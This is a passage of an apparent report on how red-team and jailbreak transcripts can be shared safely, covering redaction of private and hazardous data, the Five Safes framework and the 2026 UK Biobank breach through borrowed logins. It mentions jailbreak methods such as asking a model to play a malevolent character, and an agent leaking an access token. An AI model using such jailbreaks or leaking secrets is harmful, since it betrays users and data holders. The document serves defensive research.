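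MLCommons withheld each model's results for particular types of harm because it had only 24 requests per type and its automatic judge made too many mistakes to support a reliable margin of error. But child-safety experts had advised that results for individual models would help organisations that deal with child sexual exploitation.

Three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or the judge may have scored the answers wrongly. Outsiders could probably rule out some of these explanations if they could read the answers in the transcripts. MLCommons keeps the records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but the only outside review it describes so far is by one of its member organisations, which looked at how MLCommons had implemented the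 attacks.

### Identifiers, subsets and a printed password

Researchers who publish attack papers in 2026 often release part of the record. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a paper on how to mislead AI tools that analyse software, left the prompts out of one archive and excluded live malware, login credentials and unredacted incident data from the whole release. It linked its claims to its records with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, so if a data holder publishes the hash of a withheld transcript, an auditor who later sees the transcript can confirm that nobody has altered it since. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, however, so a researcher can't use the hash to learn what the attacker wrote.

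Other teams publish a subset. *NRT-Bench* (2026) covers 574 red-team sessions against AI operators of safety-critical control rooms. The team selected 217 for release, dropping sessions with errors, ambiguous scores or fewer than three attacker turns. It made these cuts for data quality, but they prevent outsiders from working out how often the attacks succeeded overall. The team prepared a short version of each record, with the attacker's messages and the outcome, and a version about 27 times larger that adds the defenders' turns and the judges' scores. A data holder could put different conditions on two such versions, though this team planned to publish both.

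File size is another reason for publishing less. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditRepairBench*, ran 96,000 comparisons of software-repair agents, but their main release is a 12,000-comparison subset that takes up 42 gigabytes. This isn't red-team data, but it is a useful test of how much a subset preserves. About 94% of agent pairs ranked in the same order in the subset as in the full data. Subsets are less suited to finding rare failures, because a failure that happened once would most likely be missing from a random one-in-eight sample of transcripts.

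*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) released its logs of prompts and answers in a password-protected archive and printed the password in the appendix. The password may keep the logs out of search engines and future training data, but it won't stop anyone who reads the paper. The paper released its attack templates without a password.

### Publishing nothing

Most unpublished transcripts leave no public trace, but Ganguli and colleagues documented one case. While Anthropic was preparing its 2022 collection, its staff, who were better informed than the collection's testers, attacked the models informally. They found that asking a model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, which the collection lacked. The team described the method in a few sentences but released no transcripts of it. They observed that most organisations have strong incentives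 not to share such findings.

### How private data is removed, and how much gets through

Redacting private data begins with a list of what to look for, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Software then searches the text in two main ways. Pattern matching finds text with a regular format, such as an email address or a card number. Names have no regular format, so a language-processing model has to recognise them from context. For WildChat, the Allen Institute used both methods through Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, and covered at least ten languages.

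Next, the data holder chooses what to put in place of the removed details. The tools compared in *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) can blank a detail out, replace it with something vaguer (a town with its state, say), insert a consistent label such as CUSTOMER-1, or substitute an invented detail. In an agent transcript, each detail needs the same replacement throughout. If the agent reads the customer's name at turn 4 and searches a database for it at turn 30, two different invented names would make the search look like a mistake.

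Redaction software can miss personal details, and it can remove harmless text that researchers need, so both errors need to be measured. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four redaction designs on CVs and measures both errors.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial detector found some kind of personal information in over 70% of users' queries in a sample of WildChat conversations that the Allen Institute had already redacted. That figure overstates the danger, because the detector counted organisations and people's names, including names from possibly fictional stories. But almost all the email and postal addresses it found were correctly identified, many of them belonged to real people, and one query contained a real passport number. Nearly 15% of queries also mentioned a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences, which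 a search for names and numbers would often miss.

The detector also labelled some strings as international bank account numbers. None of them were, but most were access tokens for online services, which the redaction had left in a public file. The agent prints the same kind of secret at turn 9 of the forty-turn session. *PromptPET* (2026) extracted 7,911 sensitive items remaining in 2,182 WildChat queries. It started from conversations that already appeared sensitive, so this is not an error rate for the whole collection.

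*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) rechecked school tutoring transcripts that a data provider had redacted with Presidio, and found 201 messages that still contained personal information, including 159 missed names. A few of the other misses were dates and ages, which the provider hadn't been trying to remove. Presidio had also removed text that it should have kept, a particular problem in mathematics, where ordinary numbers can look like personal data. Hacking transcripts probably have the same problem, since they contain many version numbers, network addresses and long strings of digits.

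Replacing a person's identity with a label can still create a privacy risk if the label links their conversations. The Allen Institute replaced each user's internet address with a hash, and *WildChat* (2024) states that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual. But the same address always produces the same hash. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used the hashes to group about 2.5 million conversations under 1.8 million presumed users and study how people's habits change over time. This grouping also helps anyone trying to identify a user. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) shows that a model can often infer a user's country and gender even without names.

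In the forty-turn session, replacing the customer's email with an invented one is better than blanking it out. The tester only needed a realistic complaint, so a different one would work equally well for most researchers. Substitution is harder if the agent acts on the details. If it had looked up the customer's address online, the data holder would have to invent the search results too, and the transcript would no longer reliably record what the agent did.

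### Removing hazardous detail

Hazardous detail is harder to find than private data because it has no standard form. Software can search for anything shaped like a phone number, but recognising an exploit takes someone who understands it. Hazardous detail may also be spread across the transcript. In the forty-turn session, deleting the exploit code would leave the chain of thought that describes the flaw in plain English and the error messages that reveal which library it affects. A reviewer would have to find all these passages, replace them with less specific descriptions, and then have another expert try to reconstruct the attack from what remained. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for this kind of redaction.

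*What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack one another's AI-guarded accounts and can read the attacks that got through their own defences. After reading them, players changed their defences, and those attacks succeeded less often. But players also reused the successful attacks on others. The researchers suggest, as ideas to test, describing the technique and the instruction it defeated without the exact wording, or releasing the wording after the defence has changed.

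Invented substitutes can help here too. The harmful requests that Claude rewrote for Wu and Wei are useful for training a filter, even though their wording is new, but they couldn't replace the original transcripts in a study of what a particular tester did or whether the grader was right.

| What the data holder removed | Collection | What outsiders can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that appeared to contain personal details | Anthropic, 2022 | Study many of the attempts to extract personal details |
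| The models' answers | MHJ | Check whether each jailbreak worked |
| Material on biological, chemical and computer attacks | MHJ | Test defences where failure would be most serious |
| The attackers' prompts and templates | MLCommons | Repeat the test, or build filters against those attacks |
| Sessions with ambiguous scores | NRT-Bench | Calculate the overall success rate |

The first row shows how a privacy rule can remove the material a researcher wants to study. Anthropic's team found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to get personal information out of the models. It then removed every transcript that its pattern search flagged, although the model had made up some of the details in them.

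Scale AI published the attackers' words in MHJ but removed the answers. MLCommons withheld both from its benchmark and took particular care to protect the attackers' words. Each had a plausible reason, but a data holder that removed both from the forty-turn session would have little more than the grade at turn 40 left to release, and outsiders could not check it.

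## What are the Five Safes, and do they work as a system?

Most data holders in the last section protected people by changing the transcripts, setting terms for downloading them, or both. Statistical agencies have shared sensitive records for much longer, and many plan this sharing with the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by its projects, people, settings, data and outputs together.

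The framework began at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), whose board considered a proposal in 2003 for a system on which academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. Green and Ritchie (2023) recount in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* that the proposal came with a list of four things to control: projects, people, settings and outputs. Data was added a few years later so that the framework could also describe the files ONS published openly. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, trace the name to a Google search made in New Zealand in 2013. Their working paper was the first detailed account of the framework, and Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’* (2017) is a shorter one. The framework has also influenced legislation. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, and a 2022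 Australian law turned all five into principles for sharing federal data.

### The five questions

| Dimension | Question for the data holder | Possible controls, from light to strict |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | A stated purpose; a legal and ethical checklist; review by experts |
| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? | Registration; a signed licence; compulsory training |
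| Safe settings | Does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use? | Storage rules for a downloaded copy; a monitored remote system; a supervised room |
| Safe data | Could the data itself reveal who someone is? | Removing names; blurring ages and places; releasing only totals |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal it? | Written guidance; a check of every result before release |

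The first question covers law, ethics and public benefit. For the second, data holders often look at job titles and publication lists. Desai and colleagues know of no hard evidence that these predict good behaviour, and report a strong impression among data professionals that senior people are, if anything, less reliable. They prefer training that explains the reasons for the rules. Threats of prosecution have little effect on researchers because, as far as Desai and colleagues knew, no national statistics institute had ever brought a criminal case against one for misusing data. Researchers take the loss of access or funding more seriously.

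Strict settings can backfire. Desai and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had to keep a file on a restricted server and destroy every copy, including backups, at the end of the project. To avoid the overnight backup, the researchers uploaded the file each morning and removed it each evening.

The check on outputs is there because honest researchers make mistakes. Desai and colleagues imagine a study that quotes a respondent who "didn't like living over the wig shop". It contains no name, but anyone who knows the street could work out who she is. (The methods of output checking have a section of their own.)

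Each dimension of the Five Safes is a scale, so "safe" doesn't mean harmless, and a data holder can deliberately choose a low setting on one of them. For example, a data holder who puts a file on the open internet has no control over the projects that use it. Ritchie wants data holders to say so openly instead of treating the question as irrelevant.

### One census, two set-ups

Data holders use the framework in two steps. They first answer each question separately, assuming they can arrange suitable controls on the other four. For example, if the question is whether researchers may use a health dataset to study disease, the useful answer is yes or no, assuming a suitable computer system exists. Desai and colleagues consider "It depends on the computer system" unhelpful because the ethics of the study don't change with the technology. Answering separately lets lawyers, statisticians and computer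 specialists each settle their own question without waiting for the others.

The second step is to judge all five together. If no suitable system exists, the study can't go ahead, even though its purpose is still good. Judging them together also allows trade-offs, since strict controls on people and settings can make up for data that would be dangerous on an open website.

ONS has released samples of individual records from the 2021 census of England and Wales under several sets of conditions. The table compares the loosest with the strictest to show the trade-off in practice.

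| | Public file | Secure sample |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Any purpose | Accredited projects, for statistical research only |
| People | Anyone | Accredited researchers with up-to-date training |
| Settings | Any computer | A controlled environment that the records can't leave |
| Data | 604,351 people (1%), 19 variables, location by region | About 6.2 million records (10%), 189 variables, location by local authority |
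| Outputs | No check on what users publish | A check before results leave |

Someone who searches the public file for a neighbour will probably fail. The neighbour has only a 1% chance of being in it. A record that seems to fit could belong to someone else among the several million people in the region, and the file has few details to tell them apart. ONS also swaps some records in the underlying census data, so even a perfect match might be wrong. The protection is almost entirely in the data, because ONS controls nothing else after the download.

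The secure sample has no names or addresses, but it would be much easier to search for a neighbour in it than in the public file. A local authority often has fewer than 200,000 residents, and the sample's 189 variables describe each person in great detail. ONS accepts this risk because it knows who the users are, what they are working on and where. The extra detail lets researchers study small areas and unusual combinations of circumstances that the public file is too coarse to show.

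Between the two, ONS offers 5% samples with 87 or 89 variables to people who register and accept a licence. This resembles the gated releases of AI transcripts and has the same weakness, because users get their own copy of the data.

None of these files is simply better than the others. Desai and colleagues compare the choice to eating out, where a Michelin-starred restaurant and a kebab van can both provide a good meal, for different people at different times of night. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), in its guide *Five Safes framework* (2021), says that tightening all five controls at once is counterproductive, because the restrictions heavily burden users without yielding more useful data.

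### Why Ritchie leaves the data until last

Ritchie calls projects, people and settings managerial controls, and data and outputs statistical ones. He advises settling the managerial controls first. Application forms, training courses and secure computers take time and money, but researchers who accept them can still answer their questions. Removing detail from the data may make those questions unanswerable. The data holder should therefore work out who needs the records, why, and where they will use them, and then remove only as much detail as those arrangements require.

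This is advice, not a rule of the framework, which gives no dimension priority. Sometimes the level of detail is fixed from the start, and the other controls have to fit around it. ABS also leaves the data until last but expects to go back and adjust the other controls afterwards. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* (2020), put the project above everything else because it involves asking whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, while people, settings and outputs are procedural.

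However, cost may make starting with the data the sensible choice for a large audience with simple needs. A data holder pays once to anonymise a file and can then give it to any number of people for almost nothing, whereas vetting, secure systems and output checks cost money for as long as they run.

The argument for leaving it until last is stronger for text. Desai and colleagues observe that interviews and similar material are very hard to anonymise without destroying their value, and suggest relying on the managerial controls instead. Red-team transcripts are more like interviews than census tables in this respect. Scale AI cut the models' answers from the jailbreaks it published openly. It might have been able to keep some of those answers if it had first chosen a few vetted readers and a secure environment.

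### The case against the framework

In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue that the Five Safes is fundamentally flawed. Green and Ritchie reply to them by name in only one sentence, accusing them of attacking a straw man, but address most of the same objections elsewhere in their paper.

Culnane and colleagues object that the framework is detached from privacy law. Australian law already allows organisations to share personal information with consent, and for some research in the public interest. They fear that a second set of tests will confuse people about their rights or even displace those rights. South Australia put the Five Safes into a statute in 2016 although it had no privacy law for its public sector. Green and Ritchie reply that legality is already part of safe projects. They add that modern privacy law works in a similar way, since the EU's data protection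 regulation weighs the detail in the data against the technical and organisational protection around it. The framework is therefore compatible with good law. But checking that a project is lawful gives people little protection where the law is weak, so the South Australian example still counts against relying on the framework alone.

The sharpest disagreement is over the word "safe". Culnane and colleagues point out that a data holder could make people perfectly safe by admitting nobody, and data perfectly safe by deleting it. Anything less is a matter of degree, with no defined thresholds, so an organisation can declare its data safe even when re-identification is easy. They also think "safe" sounds more reassuring than "low risk". Green and Ritchie consider this criticism a straw man because, they say, the critics read safety as absolute when the framework treats it as relative.

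That reply is only partly convincing, because the critics themselves describe safety as a position on a scale and complain that the scale is undefined. Green and Ritchie argue more convincingly elsewhere in their paper that no unit of measurement covers both a well-trained researcher and a locked room, and that even a calculated risk of re-identification depends on guesses about the attacker's motives, time and other sources of information. A precise number could therefore mislead people more than an honest judgement. Bailie and Gong (2025), who defend the framework in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, also concede that it has no quantitative measures. The framework can help a data holder organise a decision, but an outsider who hears that a project follows it learns almost nothing about the risk. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant",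 a phrase they call meaningless.

Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework treats risk as fixed at the moment of release. A trustworthy researcher's motives may change, and a harmless file may become identifying when someone publishes another dataset that can be linked to it. Cryptographers, by contrast, state how long a key of a given length should resist a given kind of attacker. Responding to a proposal for an extra dimension called "safe lifecycle", Green and Ritchie say they think the existing five can cover it, and they already teach data users to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems. So the framework allows reassessment but doesn't require it. This is a serious gap for transcripts, because an exploit becomes less dangerous after a fix, while de-identified text becomes easier to trace with each new model.

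Another complaint is that the framework encourages box-ticking and gives no preference to strong technical methods. The critics' main example is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise so that published statistics reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. Green and Ritchie accept that the Five Safes can be used as a box-ticking exercise, but blame the people using it, not the framework. Bailie and Gong reply that differential privacy fits inside the framework as a way of measuring part of the safety of data and outputs, but covers nothing else. Its mathematical guarantee can be the same for the records of patients with a stigmatised disease as for a coffee shop's log of who takes which milk, and it takes no account of who receives the results. It also works best for totals and averages, which don't help a researcher who needs to read a particular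 conversation.

Culnane and colleagues note several difficulties with reviewing projects: applicants describe their own, few follow their plans exactly, and nobody can foresee every later use of the results. The UK's statistics regulator has the opposite worry, that approval is too narrow. In *the success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model*, Humpherson describes researchers who can't know in advance which variables will matter and must apply again when they find out. He suggests approving broader "safe programmes" instead. Ritchie told him that the risk of delay gives researchers a strong incentive to ask for as much data as possible at the outset. Researchers searching transcripts for failures nobody has thought of would also struggle to know in advance what data they need.

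The critics also say that the framework favours governments that want to release data over the citizens the data describes. Ritchie would answer that it is neutral, because both cautious and open organisations can use it. Green and Ritchie also cite work that rules out any project without an ethical basis, whatever the other controls. But the framework does not correct for the fact that, as Bailie and Gong observe, the body that wants to share the data assesses its own plan.

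The last and most damaging objection is that the other controls can't make up for a weak one. Supporters often compare the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, where turning one up makes up for turning another down. Culnane and colleagues compare them to a house of cards. They ask whether the other four controls could compensate for a poorly vetted researcher. In a remote secure environment, the researcher could record the screen. A dishonest applicant could describe an excellent project and then do something else, and banning the applicant later wouldn't undo the harm. Anonymised data has often turned out to be identifiable, and checks on outputs are little use against someone who ignores them.

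Green and Ritchie agree that the controls depend on one another. They write that independence is "one of the few things the Five Safes are very definitely not". Some of the confusion comes from the framework's own supporters. Desai and colleagues headed a section "Dimensions are independent", by which they meant that a data holder can consider each one separately. OpenSAFELY, a platform for health data, still describes "5 independent dimensions" in its guide *Safe data access*. But a single event can defeat several controls even if the data holder considered each one separately. How much this matters depends on how often it happens.

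### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose a data holder has one control for each dimension, and each control misses one attempt at misuse in ten. These numbers are invented. If the failures are statistically independent, so that one control's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that an attempt gets past all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

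Now suppose that one attempt in 100 comes through a borrowed account. Desai and colleagues mention one way this could happen: researchers who can't do the analysis themselves become frustrated and share their access with someone who has no approval. The borrower gets an approved project, a vetted person's name and a working login, so the controls on projects, people and settings all fail together. Only the controls on data and outputs remain, and both of them fail in one such attempt out of 100. The other 99% of attempts still face all five controls. The overall chance of success is therefore

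0.01 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,100.

Borrowed accounts make up only 1% of attempts but raise the risk elevenfold. Testing the controls one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because each of the three affected controls would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. Multiplying the five measured rates would give an estimated risk of only about 1 in 77,000.

The risk grows if the data holder relies on the framework's central trade-off and keeps more detail in the data because the other controls are strict. It grows further if the borrower photographs the screen, because the photograph bypasses the output check. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

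| Assumption | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Five independent controls, each failing one time in ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| One attempt in 100 uses a borrowed account | 1 in 9,100 |
| The data keeps more detail, so that control fails nine times in ten | 1 in 1,000 |
| Borrowers photograph the screen and avoid the output check | 1 in 110 |

The house of cards image is too pessimistic for the second row, where the two remaining controls still stop 99% of the borrowers. It fits the last row much better, because nine in ten borrowers succeed when the only remaining control is the one on data, which the data holder has deliberately weakened.

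One remedy is to count controls that fail together as a single control. Tam (2021), in *On a disclosure probability statement for the 5 safes framework*, derives an upper limit on the risk by multiplying across the five dimensions, and proposes merging some controls that aren't independent. Green and Ritchie criticise the paper for assuming independence, but merging works in the simple example. The merged control, covering projects, people and settings, fails in about 1.1% of attempts. Multiplying that by the failure rates for data and outputs gives 1 in 9,100, the correct answer for the second row. But the data holder has to know which controls to merge, and a borrower with a camera adds a fourth control to the group that fails together.

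Green and Ritchie are right that real data holders don't know these probabilities. But data holders can list the events that worry them, such as a borrowed account, a stolen laptop or a bribed employee, and ask which controls would still work in each case. The answers show where to spend money. In the last row of the table, halving the failure rate of project review leaves the risk at about 1 in 110. Halving the number of borrowed accounts, for instance by checking more often who is at the keyboard, cuts it to about 1 in 220.

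## What does a secure research environment prevent, and what does it miss?

A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved researchers analyse data they can't take away. Some data holders call it a trusted research environment or a secure data environment. It is at the strict end of the Five Safes scale for settings. It normally has an airlock, a checkpoint that every file must pass through to enter or leave.

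In April 2026, records from a platform of this kind, run by the charity UK Biobank without an airlock, appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping website. Two of the people responsible had apparently used colleagues' accounts, much like the borrower in the invented example above.

### One researcher's route through the system

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether a common heartburn drug makes hip fractures more likely. He first applies to the data holder with his question and a list of the records he needs. UK Biobank (2026) describes its checks on applicants in an annex to the investigation of its breach. An institution must have a record of genuine health research and be in a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background, and the institution signs a contract that forbids passing the data on. These steps are meant to keep out people with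 no legitimate purpose, and the contract lets the data holder hold the institution responsible.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patient records held by English GPs, requires researchers to take a course taught by ONS or the UK Data Service, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*. The course covers data security and the ways in which published results can reveal facts about individuals. It is meant to prevent honest mistakes, such as publishing a table in which one cell describes a single patient.

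A researcher logs in with a password and a code from their phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. This doesn't stop the researcher from lending a colleague the account and reading the code out.

After logging in, a researcher sees the desktop of a remote computer that the data holder controls. Only an image of the screen reaches the researcher's laptop, and the records stay where they are. The remote computer has no internet connection, and the researcher can't copy text from it and paste it into an email. These restrictions stop the researcher from uploading a file to a website and stop a malicious program from sending data out. They don't stop the researcher from photographing the screen. If each screen shows 50 patients, copying even a few columns for 500,000 people would take 10,000 photographs, so this is a poor way to steal a whole database, but it works well for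 one patient's record.

A researcher studying patient records wants to bring in a program he has already written and a list of drug codes. Staff inspect both at the airlock, because an imported program could attack the system, and an imported list of names and birth dates could help him work out who the patients are. Inside, his workspace contains only the records approved for his project. If he is dishonest, or someone takes over his account, the rest of the collection isn't exposed.

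When the researcher has his results, he asks to export them. The files stay in the airlock until a checker has confirmed that they contain only statistics and no patient-level data. The next section covers the rules checkers apply. The export check is the main defence against someone who has passed every earlier step and wants to take the data out.

The system also logs which account connected, when, and which files it used. Logs don't prevent misuse by themselves, although people may behave better if they know about them. If someone reads the logs, they help the data holder notice misuse and trace it to an account, but they don't show who was using that account.

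When the project ends, the data holder closes the account so that nobody keeps access without a reason. UK Biobank also checks finished papers against the approved plan, and their authors against its list of registered researchers. The author check can reveal that an unregistered colleague worked on the data, but only if the paper lists that colleague as an author.

### Three designs

The UK Data Service, a national archive of social and economic data, runs its Secure Lab roughly as described above. Researchers can see individual records, sort them, look at odd cases, and notice when a variable doesn't mean what its label suggests. In return, they must apply, take a course, work with a limited choice of software, and wait whenever they want to take something out. The design relies heavily on the researcher, who can read everything in the project.

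OpenSAFELY removes that reliance by never showing researchers an individual record. The epidemiologist would write his program on his own computer and test it on dummy data, which has the same layout as the real records but describes no real patients. He would then submit the program to run on the servers of the companies that already store GPs' records. The Bennett Institute describes four levels of access. Developers at those companies can see the raw records. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version without direct identifiers, and a few staff can see the extracts prepared for each study. Researchers see only aggregated results, such as counts and averages, which two trained people check independently before release.

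With this design, OpenSAFELY can offer analysis of the records of more than 58 million people, but users must already know how to work with health records and manage code with professional tools. They can use only a fixed set of curated variables, and the code they run becomes public within a year. They can't look at a strange case to find out what went wrong. If the real records have a quirk that the dummy data lacks, a researcher will probably learn of it only from a failed run or an implausible total.

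The third approach uses a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The data holder compares this hash with that of the program it approved. If they match, the data holder sends the key that decrypts the data, and the program runs and returns only the result everyone agreed on.

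A secure enclave is useful when neither side wants to show its material to the other. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. The aim was to let AISI test a model without receiving a copy of it or showing Anthropic its questions. The trial used public stand-ins for both the model and the questions, including GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download. It is evidence that the arrangement can run, but very little evidence of how it would withstand an attack. Other researchers have broken enclaves, in some cases by attaching inexpensive equipment to a machine they had physical access to.

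The hardware can confirm which program ran, but a person still has to read the program and decide whether it is harmless. A program that includes patients' records in its results would pass the hardware check if the reviewer had approved it.

| | Secure Lab | OpenSAFELY | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sees | Individual records | Aggregated results | Whatever the agreed program returns |
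| What a borrowed account allows | Reading and photographing records | Seeing unreleased totals and submitting code | Running the agreed program |
| Whom the data holder must still trust | Researchers and output checkers | A few staff, the record companies and output checkers | The chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program |
| Main cost to the researcher | Waiting for checks, with limited software | Programming skill, and no browsing | Settling the program in advance and finding faults without seeing the data |

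Only the Secure Lab's design works without major changes for someone who has to read a particular conversation. It is also the design where a borrowed account does the most damage.

### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered either statistics that anyone could already download or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

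The listing in the email advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. UK Biobank explains in a procurement document that it gives each approved project its own set of participant identifiers. A few rows were therefore enough to trace the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that an unregistered postgraduate had logged in as a colleague registered on the project, exported the data and put it up for sale.

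UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital after a contractor obtained an extract from the seller. The lead researcher at Tongji gave a similar account, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's login.

Nobody has explained the remaining listing, which offered code for extracting protein measurements. It included a screenshot with identifiers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and said it wasn't the one his project had received. UK Biobank confirmed this and traced the dataset to a different project, led from the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June, UK Biobank still didn't know how the Beijing project's identifiers had got into the screenshot. It banned both hospitals in the Beijing project and said it might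 reconsider when the investigation ended.

The evidence for the borrowed accounts is weaker than the evidence for which projects were involved, because an identifier can be traced to a project but not to a person. The Second Xiangya project also held older files that it had been allowed to download, so the identifiers alone couldn't prove that the data came from the platform. The rest of the story comes from the hospitals, which might well prefer to blame an unregistered outsider. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, a group of board members and outside advisers that investigated the breach, acknowledged that it had little chance to verify what the hospitals said. UK Biobank had also begun reviewing access logs dating back to mid-2024, but expected that they might be incomplete.

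The committee believes that nobody bought the data from these listings. However, UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract, so at least one seller was willing and able to supply data. On 25 April a second anonymous researcher warned about a Chinese training company called MUMDATA. UK Biobank couldn't link the sample dataset in that message to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

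### How the records got out

In August 2024, UK Biobank had tried to prevent downloads by marking every file it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable. But researchers have to be able to take out their results, so the platform let them download any file they had made. If someone copied participants' records into a new file, perhaps after changing them a little, the platform treated that file as results. A rule forbade this and the compulsory training covered it, but no person or program checked what the file contained.

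*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, written in March 2026 by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, pointed out that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank already knew that checks were missing. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place, and in February 2026 it began looking for a company to build an automated system. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff because so many people used the platform. That is a real obstacle, but diagnosis codes and other health records meanwhile stayed on the platform without the check that all three bodies considered necessary for GP records.

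UK Biobank could also have truthfully said that it followed the Five Safes. Under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications. That review may catch a careless table in a paper, but it comes too late to stop a file from leaving, and it misses people who sell data without submitting a paper.

Monitoring didn't catch the exports either. The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it has happened. UK Biobank also paid a firm to search the internet and the dark web for its data. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

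### Closure and the nine recommendations

UK Biobank told the data protection regulator on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba removed the listings. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone, which ended analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers the same day to tell them.

The first remedies UK Biobank announced were modest. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports a strict limit on the size of exported files and a daily review of exports, with automated checks to follow around the end of the year. A size limit would do little to stop a patient thief, because a table with a seven-digit identifier and a four-character diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people takes up about 6.5 megabytes, roughly the size of two phone photos. UK Biobank later decided to keep the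 platform closed until it could check what data was being exported.

In June the Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all.

| Subject | What UK Biobank is to do |
|---|---|
| Internal reporting | Tell a standing committee of the board about an incident within 24 hours |
| Participants | Be able to email or post a letter to all of them on the same day |
| Hacking | Commission an outside review of its systems |
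| Access procedures | Review them from start to finish, including monitoring and penalties |
| Detection | Set up a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data |
| Downloaded copies | Have researchers delete them, and audit whether they did |
| Exports | Build an airlock, run by hand at first and automated later |
| Re-identification | Commission research on the risk, taking newer AI models into account |
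| Appetite for risk | Have the board decide how much it will accept, and add controls to match |

Of the nine recommendations, the airlock deals most directly with the April exports. Several others concern the response, which was slow in places. The full board heard a week after the tip, and many participants learned of the breach from the news. None of the nine specifically addresses shared accounts, though the review of access procedures could cover them. The omission is surprising because borrowed logins are the only explanation anyone has offered for two of the listings. UK Biobank had already begun requiring a phone code after earlier alerts, but a willing colleague can still help someone else log in.

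Checking exports will make a breach like April's harder, but not impossible as the committee expects, because a researcher could still photograph records or disguise them in a file that looks like results. The committee itself warns that records could also leak without bad intent, since an AI model trained on participants' records may later reproduce them. A checker can't tell whether a model will do this by looking at its numbers.

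Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the breach to argue for oversight that continues after the data holder has granted access. The case fits their argument well because, according to the hospitals, UK Biobank had vetted the right people, but others then used their logins. They also want institutions to answer for what happens to the data after access is granted, which would give a hospital a reason to care who is logging in. UK Biobank's ban on whole institutions already works this way, though it also penalizes colleagues who did nothing wrong.

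### The older copies

An airlock cannot protect data that researchers downloaded before it was in place. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download de-identified records to their own computers. UK Biobank says no other way of sharing data on that scale was feasible in 2012. The researchers promised to keep the files secure and delete them when their projects ended.

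About 700 institutions whose contracts have run out haven't confirmed that they deleted their UK Biobank data. In April 2026, around 1,200 projects were still entitled to keep their copies, the last of them until April 2027, and about 200 institutions had exemptions from the newer ban on downloads. UK Biobank can audit some of them but, like the owners of gated transcript collections, it can't be sure that every copy is gone.

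These copies mostly leak by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers upload a folder to a public site without noticing that it also contains participants' records. UK Biobank acknowledged in March that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute puts the number of public leaks at hundreds in a year and says that two facts about a person can be enough to find their record in leaked data. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. Rocher could still be right, because people who identify a stranger in a leaked file have no reason to report it.

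We can learn little from the accidents about how well secure environments work, because the data was outside one when it leaked. They are better evidence for having one, since researchers can't accidentally upload records that never left the platform.

### Has the platform reopened?

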